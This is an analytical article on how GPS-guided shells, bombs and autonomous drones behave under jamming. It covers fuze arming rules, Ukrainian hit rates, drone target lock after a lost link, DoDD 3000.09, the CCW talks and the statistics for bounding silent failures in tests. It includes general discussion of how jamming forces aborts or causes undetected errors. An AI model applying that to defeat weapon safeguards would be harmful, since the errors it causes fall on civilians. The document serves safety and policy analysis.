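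By default, the fuze doesn't detonate the shell. Salyers (2008), in a briefing to fuze engineers, describes two locks released by physical events. The acceleration of the gun launch releases the first, which must open at 1,700 g and stay shut at 300 g. The second opens after a sensor detects that the shell's spin has slowed. A timer also keeps the shell safe until it is clear of the gun. Even then, the fuze stays unarmed until it receives an arm command just before the final approach. Salyers doesn't say that the guidance computer withholds this command when it has no fix, but that is the most likely explanation for the behaviour DOT&E described. By 2006 the programme had completed tests to ensure that shells that fail to guide properly don't detonate, according to *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles*.

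A shell that doesn't explode still weighs 48 kilograms and has to land somewhere, so this safe state depends on choosing an empty piece of ground. *Excalibur XM982*, a 2007 briefing, assigns the fire direction centre to examine the default impact point and recompute the mission if necessary. In a letter to Congress, *XM982 Excalibur Precision Engagement Projectile*, the Pentagon's test office called the management of these impact points "less than satisfactory" and asked for better software and training.

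Another guided fuze, the Precision Guidance Kit (PGK), turns an ordinary shell into a guided one. About five seconds before impact, it estimates whether the shell will land within 150 metres of the target, as a product manager explained to the U.S. Army in 2013. If not, the shell lands without exploding. His successor confirmed in Stars and Stripes' *GPS-guided artillery shoot at Grafenwöhr draws international interest* that the fuze "does not arm" in that case.

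The rule costs little when guidance works. If misses are Gaussian and equally spread in all directions, the share of shells that land more than $R$ from the target is

$$P(r > R) = 2^{-(R/\text{CEP})^2}$$

With the kit's CEP of 50 metres, only one shell in 512 misses by more than 150 metres. The Army gives unguided shells a CEP of 267 metres at maximum range, so about 80% of them would miss by more than 150 metres. If guidance failed, most shells would therefore be duds, as intended, provided that the fuze's estimate is right. But a false position that happened to agree with the planned path would pass the test.

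The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit that guides an ordinary bomb to set coordinates, instead continues without GPS. Its CEP is 5 metres with GPS and 30 metres or less without it for flights of up to 100 seconds, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38*. The fact sheet mentions no rule that withholds arming. The 30-metre figure holds only if the aircraft gives the bomb a starting position and velocity of GPS quality. A velocity error of 0.3 metres per second at release produces a position error of 30 metres after 100 seconds, and a velocity error of 10 metres per second produces one of a kilometre.

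### What jamming did to them in Ukraine

Ukraine stopped using Excalibur shells after Russian jamming sharply reduced their accuracy. More than half hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10% did some months later, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained. Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times, reported that the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August in a study of nearly 3,000 shells, and that the cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million.

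The assessments blame jamming, but they caution that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many impacts went unobserved. Kyiv Post adds that wrong target coordinates or skipped programming steps could have contributed. Neither account reports how many of the shells that missed were duds and how many exploded in the wrong place, a difference that matters much more to people near the target than to an artillery commander, who counts both as failures.

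JDAM bombs missed by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres in the weeks after Russia discovered that they didn't resist jamming. The largest miss was 40 times the published 30-metre CEP, so that figure can't have applied to that bomb. Kyiv Post doubts that Ukraine's Soviet-designed aircraft could give the bombs the encrypted GPS data that Western aircraft provide, and false satellite signals may also have pulled some off course. Ukraine kept using JDAMs after the manufacturer delivered an improved version, and the hit rate was above 60% for much of the year. Continuing with a bounded error is reasonable only while the conditions behind the bound hold, and a bomb that doesn't check those conditions will continue even after they fail.

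All these munitions check at most their own position. People choose the target coordinates, and no navigation alarm can detect an error in that choice, so a munition with a perfect position fix can still hit the wrong target. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times cites a CNN report that, according to preliminary findings, US Central Command had based the target coordinates on outdated intelligence.

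A weapon that recognises its own target must identify an object as well as locate it. The Army planned for later versions of Excalibur to do this. DOT&E wrote in 2004 that technology for telling individual targets apart was unproven, and that earlier smart projectiles had done worse against targets with countermeasures. The technology has improved a great deal since then, but designers still cannot calculate an equivalent of circular error probable (CEP) for a network whose sensor input is jammed.

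### Drones that continue after the link is lost

Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. UNIAN, relaying an August 2026 Business Insider article, describes how it works:

1. The operator finds a target in the drone's video and marks it for the guidance software.
2. The software follows the marked object and corrects the drone's course, even if the object moves.
3. If jamming cuts the video or the control link, the drone continues towards the object.

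Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, called the function "very useful". Operators often lose the signal just before impact, and jamming isn't always the cause. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, communicates through Starlink and can lose its connection when a steep dive turns its antenna away from the satellite.

A lost link and lost perception are separate failures, and they call for different responses:

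| | The camera shows the target clearly | The image is degraded or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| **Link working** | The operator can confirm the target or break off | The operator may notice that the lock has moved to another object |
| **Link lost** | The drone can reach the marked target, but nobody can stop it if a civilian appears | The drone may follow the wrong object, and nobody can notice |

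A radio jammer cuts the drone's link without affecting its camera image, while smoke, glare and camouflage interfere with perception but leave the link working. A weapon that aborts whenever it loses its link therefore gives up many attacks in which its perception works well. A weapon that continues whenever its camera still works makes no allowance for cases where the link is lost and perception is also wrong. Such cases may be more likely in the final dive, which can break the link while the target's size and appearance in the image are changing fastest.

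Operators and makers have said much more about lost links than about drones locking onto the wrong object. None of those quoted by UNIAN, UNN or Air Force Times gives a rate at which drones lose a lock or transfer it to another object. Bohdan Sas, president of the drone company Buntar Aerospace, told Business Insider that final target lock and guidance are "relatively easy" to automate. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, was more cautious. He told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged, and that his company's drones strike only on the operator's command, to protect civilians. Failing to capture a target wastes an opportunity but doesn't send a drone at the wrong object, so his figure doesn't measure wrong locks.

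One expert interviewed by UNN said that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten civilians or friendly forces. He would have an operator guide it to the target area first. Iryna Terekh of Fire Point, which makes long-range drones, also told UNN that a person should make the final decision.

Some drones already do more than lock onto a target. In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled nearby in trucks. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. With that design, a confident false detection would arm the warhead. On a bomber base, most objects that resemble bombers are bombers, and a mistake would probably only waste the drone, but the same rule would be far more dangerous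 in a city.

The Latvian company Origin Robotics took the opposite approach with Blaze, an interceptor drone that locks on to its target autonomously after a person has confirmed the engagement. If Blaze loses its link, it destroys itself. This protects against an attack that nobody can supervise, but it also lets a jammer defeat the interceptor by cutting the link.

### The abort-or-continue dilemma

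A weapon that aborts when jammed gives the enemy an easy defence against it. A jammer only has to trigger the abort rule, not damage the weapon or hide the target. The enemy can keep a jammer running next to whatever it most wants to protect, and cause aborts even when the weapon's perception still works. Ukraine's experience with Excalibur suggests that soldiers quickly abandon a weapon that jamming makes unreliable. Enemy artillery or launchers that survive as a result go on killing people on the soldiers' own side.

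The military case for continuing an attack is strongest for target lock, because a person has already chosen the object, often seconds earlier, and the software only carries out that decision. Aborting can also cause harm, since the drone and its warhead still come down somewhere.

A weaker argument relies on numbers. Molfar Intelligence Institute writes that even if the algorithms of mass-produced autonomous weapons were wrong 25% of the time, the quantity of weapons would make up for it. This is correct for destroying a target. If each of three drones has a 75% chance of hitting it and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

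$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$$

But a thousand such drones also make about 250 errors. Some of those drones will hit empty ground and others may hit homes, and sending more drones increases the harm. Drones that run the same software may also make the same mistake at the same place, in which case the extra drones don't even improve the chance of hitting the target.

The humanitarian case for stopping begins with the people a mistaken strike would kill. They had no part in the decision, and nobody can reverse their deaths. If the weapon aborts instead, the side that launched it loses an opportunity but can often try again. Jamming also makes a mistaken strike more likely and cuts off the operator who could have stopped it, sometimes at the same moment. An operator who sees a child walk up to the target vehicle can still steer the weapon away, but a drone that only follows the vehicle will continue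 toward it.

Operators also find it harder to learn from a weapon that continues its attack than from one that aborts. An abort leaves a record that something went wrong, but if a drone loses its link and hits a tractor, its operators may believe it hit a launcher. Over many missions, they could come to trust the system without ever seeing its worst errors.

Whether a weapon should stop or continue depends on the situation. Stopping is clearly better for a munition over a town with no urgent target, and continuing is often better for a ship's defenses when a missile is seconds away. Between these cases, the answer depends largely on facts missing from the public accounts, especially how often a locked drone ends up on the wrong object. Without that figure, it is plausible that target lock merely carries out the operator's choice when the target is a truck alone on an open road, but unproven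 when the truck is in traffic.

### Requiring positive evidence to fire

Designers can reduce the dilemma with a positive-evidence rule, which keeps the weapon unarmed until every required condition is confirmed, as Excalibur's fuze does. A missing message then prevents arming just as a bad one would. Under an ordinary abort rule, the weapon fires unless an alarm stops it, so a broken or disconnected monitor has the same effect as good input.

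For a target-lock drone, the conditions could be:

- An operator marked this object while the link was working.
- The lock has not broken since then, and the object's size and motion have changed as the drone's approach predicts.
- Contrast around the object is high enough for the recognition distance that testers measured.
- The time since the operator's last confirmation is below a limit.
- The drone is inside the permitted area.

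A high confidence score from the network can be an additional requirement on this list, but it isn't sufficient evidence, because a confident error also produces a high score. The other conditions are useful to the extent that they can fail separately from the network. The check on size and motion is the weakest of them because it uses the same camera, and it could still pass if the lock has moved to a neighbouring truck.

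The rule also lets an enemy try to force an abort by denying any of its conditions, and smoke may now be enough. Designers can reduce this problem by using evidence that is harder to jam. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile is less susceptible to jamming because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, including one that matches the terrain with a stored map. A weapon with two independent sources of evidence can lose one and still meet the rule, so it needs to abort less often.

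### Limits of time and area

A time limit needs only a clock, which neither a radio jammer nor fog affects. The limit restricts how much the scene can change between a person's last look and the strike. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 8 metres in 5 seconds and 450 metres in 5 minutes, so an operator's judgement that nobody was near a target is still fairly good evidence after 5 seconds but almost worthless after 5 minutes. A limit of a few seconds would allow most uses of target lock, since the link often fails just before impact, but would rule out a long independent search.

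An area limit is harder to enforce because spoofing can hide that the drone has left the area. The clock can help here too, because a drone that flies at 30 metres per second in a wind of 10 metres per second can travel no more than 2.4 kilometres in 60 seconds, whatever its receiver reports. If the operator confirms the drone's starting position, a circle of that radius around it is a boundary that the enemy can't move by jamming or deception. This boundary is crude, and would be far too large over a city.

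These limits reduce the harm a wrong answer can do, but they don't improve perception. If an area contains only military equipment, a wrong engagement may waste a drone, a loss of 1 instead of 99. A system that is right 60% of the time then has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so even poor perception is tolerable. Unlike any monitor or confidence threshold, the limits also work when every alarm has failed. The Swedish drone that Amir describes used an area limit, choosing its own target within a human-drawn map, though the map protected people only as far as the drone knew its position.

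What the area contains therefore matters most. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that a Russian drone sent to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 hit the wall of an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below. A tight limit around the gas station would not have saved them. The city has since put plastic sheeting at odd angles around its propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If that works, drones may miss the tanks, but nobody outside the Russian programme knows what the drones are designed to do when they can't find a tank.

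## What do rules and tests require of this behaviour?

US policy on autonomous weapons already includes limits on time and area. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, a directive dated 25 January 2023. The directive applies to autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human input, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected.

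### The Pentagon's directive

Under the directive, realistic testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon meets three requirements, which the Department of Defense lists together:

- **Countermeasures.** The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures.
- **Limits.** It completes engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it ends the engagement or gets more input from an operator before continuing.
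- **Robustness.** It is robust enough to minimise the probability and the consequences of failures.

Jamming is a realistic and practicable countermeasure, so a developer who tests only in clear conditions hasn't met the first requirement. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, notes that the directive originally limited only the duration of an engagement. The limit on area was added later.

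A weapon can meet the duty to end an engagement only if something on board detects that it has left its limits. A clock can detect that time has run out, but if the weapon's perception fails without warning, it can attack the wrong object within the permitted time and area. The clause doesn't explicitly require a weapon to recognise that its perception is degraded. A strict reader could argue that it implies this, because a weapon can't break off a mistaken attack without some check on its perception, but a developer under pressure could read it as requiring only a timer and a geographic boundary.

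Two other provisions are more relevant to the problem. The operator's interface must give transparent feedback on system status, which could include a jamming flag. And if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses communications, it must not select new targets by itself. A drone whose lock shifts from the marked truck to the one beside it would in effect break that rule, but it might not be able to detect the change.

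Scharre notes that the 2023 text replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement. The new wording is more accurate about what testing can show, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a system will never fail. However, the clause gives no figure for the acceptable failure rate or the confidence required.

This wording may change soon. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update its policy. One of the memorandum's four pillars, "assurance", is that AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a news report from Formosa Deportiva, says the Pentagon had 90 days to revise its policy on autonomy in weapons. If so, the deadline passed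 in early September, and a new version could already be in force or close to it.

The Pentagon also approved a revision of US targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. In it, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the department moves to monitoring, flags will matter more, because a person who watches a system mostly intervenes when something looks wrong.

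### British and European guidance

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts into practice a set of ethical principles. One of them requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. "Demonstrably" implies a need for evidence, but the principle sets no limit on errors that the system fails to flag, and a developer could try to satisfy it with accuracy figures alone.

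Civil aviation guidance is more specific. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, applicants should define the operating conditions a learned component is designed for, monitor whether its inputs stay within them, and alert users when they don't. In a weapon, such a monitor would need to flag unfamiliar jamming even if the network's confidence stayed high. Like any out-of-distribution detector, it could still miss a convincing forged signal.

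### The text agreed in Geneva

The 128 states parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a final report on lethal autonomous weapons, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to states a week later, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

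As he described it, the text affirms that international humanitarian law applies, requires human judgement and control, and lists measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Those measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is the part of his description most relevant to degraded perception, because people can't understand a network's likely effects under jamming unless someone has measured how it behaves there. But the requirement concerns only what people know, so a state could meet it by studying a weapon that never flags its own failures and then restricting where the weapon may be used.

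The group had considered stronger wording. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. It blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for weakening the text. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provided for limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, and for weapons to deactivate or destroy themselves. Such measures would contain the harm from a silent failure but would not detect the failure.

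States also argued about testing in the final week, in a debate on draft paragraph 40 transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine, which is using such weapons in a war, called realistic simulations "pivotal" and said they must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. It also called the criteria of predictability and reliability common sense. Britain suggested requiring simulations only "when necessary", since developers might establish a weapon's performance by other means.

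Some of the resistance to the dropped words was reasonable. Australia observed that the terms have separate technical meanings, and wanted weapons to be "adequately" predictable and explainable. Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, had asked what standard of predictability and reliability the text would set. No weapon is perfectly predictable, so an unqualified requirement could rule out every weapon or, if states interpreted it loosely, none. A measurable standard would answer this objection better than deleting the words.

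Just before the report's adoption, the chair explained that the text's description of the weapons it covers depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. The description includes weapons that select objects to attack on their own within a class of targets. In the United Nations transcript, he distinguished such a class from a specific group of targets that personnel have identified themselves. A drone that uses target lock only to follow a truck marked by an operator may therefore fall outside the description, even though a silent tracking error could lead it to a different truck.

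### Too weak or strong enough?

Austria told the September meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations", and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France was more positive, but listed subjects that the report leaves out, including the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations and the legal review of modified systems. Such reviews matter for learned perception because retraining a network on new jamming data can change its behaviour on inputs it used to handle correctly.

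Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. That could be true of a weapon that is more accurate than the alternative, but accuracy on clean input isn't evidence of accuracy under jamming. The United States praised the report as a collective success and asked for more time on how existing law applies and when states should review modified systems. India warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

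The treaty's review conference took up the matter in November. After five days it gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". About 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

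The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Whether such a ban would cover a weapon with learned perception depends on how states define "unpredictable". They could define it through tests, for example by treating a weapon as unpredictable under any kind of jamming for which nobody has established an upper limit on its rate of silent failures.

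### Scoring each trial

A test of this kind needs two judgements about each trial: whether the perception system's answer was right, and whether anything flagged it.

| | No flag | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The weapon acts correctly | Needless abort |
| **Wrong answer** | Silent failure | The abort rule can act |

Tests should bound the share of all trials that end in a silent failure, meaning an error the weapon does not flag. This share equals $P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{wrong})$. Accuracy alone can rank weapons in the wrong order. Suppose weapon A is wrong in 50 of 1,000 jammed trials and flags 10 of those errors, while weapon B is wrong in 300 of 1,000 and flags 285. Weapon A is more accurate but has 40 silent failures, compared with 15 for weapon B.

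A weapon that flags every answer would have no silent failures and no military use. The test therefore also needs a minimum share of right, unflagged answers, on clean input and under jamming. (A risk–coverage curve presents the same trade-off across many thresholds.)

The scoring rules should be fixed in advance, because small choices can change the result:

- A flag counts only if it reaches the decision logic while the weapon can still break off. A warning in the last half-second of a dive is a silent failure for practical purposes.
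- A missed object counts as a wrong answer. Otherwise, a network that overlooks civilians in fog would score well.
- Confidence below the weapon's threshold counts as a flag, but only at the threshold that the weapon will use in service.
- For a tracker, the answer is right only if it is still following the object that the operator marked.

### What to vary

Each alarm misses different types of jamming, so a test should include noise, deception and structured interference for radio sensors, and glare, smoke, fog and decoys for cameras.

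Silent failures, in which jamming causes errors without triggering an alarm, are most likely at intermediate jamming strengths, so the strongest jamming is not always the most dangerous. Testers should therefore increase the strength in small steps and add trials around the level where accuracy starts to fall.

The timing of jamming is easy to overlook. An Excalibur shell that never acquires GPS behaves differently from one that loses it near the target, so jamming that starts before launch and jamming that starts late are separate conditions. The speed of onset also matters because, like the subtle stage of the attack on the yacht, a jammer that ramps up over a minute could evade an alarm triggered by sudden changes.

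Four types, five strengths and three onsets give 60 combinations. With 300 trials in all, each combination gets five.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the true rate of silent failures is $s$. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-s)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-s)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

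If 300 trials produce no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 0.99%. The 95% describes the test procedure, not the network's confidence scores. If the true error rate were 1% or more, 300 trials without an error would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Independent trials with no silent failure | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
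| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

One silent failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. A tester who wants a bound of 1% while allowing one failure should plan for 473 trials from the start. Repeating a failed test until it passes isn't valid. A weapon with a true silent-failure rate of 1% passes a single 300-trial test about 5% of the time, but over ten attempts with no changes, it passes at least once about 40% of the time. If the developer does change the network, the earlier trials no longer count towards the bound, because they tested a different system.

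A good weapon can also fail this requirement. With a true silent-failure rate of 0.1%, it would still have at least one silent failure in 300 trials about 26% of the time.

The bottom row of the table shows why aviation doesn't establish very small integrity risks by counting clean trials alone. Developers of a network have no noise model like RAIM's to calculate from, so they depend much more on trials, which can realistically support claims of a risk of about one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what the weapon could hit by mistake.

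### Why the mix matters

The 1% bound applies to the mix of jamming in the test. If the 300 trials cover 20 kinds of jamming, with 15 trials each and no silent failures, the bound for any one kind is 18%. An enemy who finds the worst kind and uses only that could therefore cause silent failures in up to 18% of engagements without contradicting the test result. Bounding every kind at 1% takes 299 trials of each without a silent failure, or 5,980 in total.

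A change in how often the enemy uses each kind of jamming has a similar effect. If a weapon fails silently in 10% of deception trials and never under noise, its overall rate of silent failure is 0.5% in a test where 5% of the jamming is deception, but 5% in a war where half of it is. Testers should publish results for each kind separately, so that commanders can recalculate the rate when the enemy changes its methods.

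### Independent trials, simulations and adaptive opponents

Video frames from one flight are correlated, so 300 of them aren't 300 independent trials. Statisticians often approximate the effective number of trials as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per flight and $\rho$ is the correlation between frames from the same flight. Ten flights with 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.5 give about 19 effective trials, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 14%. If the frames within each flight always succeed or fail together, only ten trials remain and the bound is 26%. The safest choice is to score each flight once.

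Flights are expensive and live jamming is legally restricted, so most trials will have to be simulations. If 3,000 simulated trials produce no confident errors, they bound the error rate at 0.1% in the simulator. That bound may not hold under real jamming if the simulator only adds noise to finished images, as many of the radar studies do. Ukraine's insistence on realistic simulations therefore matters for statistical as well as legal reasons. Testers can repeat a sample of the simulated conditions in live trials and compare the results. Sixty live trials could reveal a large inaccuracy in the simulator, although even with no confident errors they would bound the live rate at only 4.9%.

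None of these bounds covers an opponent who learns from the results, and the US directive specifically mentions adaptive adversaries. To meet that requirement, a separate team could try to cause silent failures with equipment an enemy might have, adjusting its methods after each attempt. Its results belong in a separate report because the team chooses attacks for their effect, not at random. Any silent failure it causes shows the developers a weakness to fix, but a month without one is useful but limited evidence that the system can resist attack, since an enemy may have years and a captured weapon to study.
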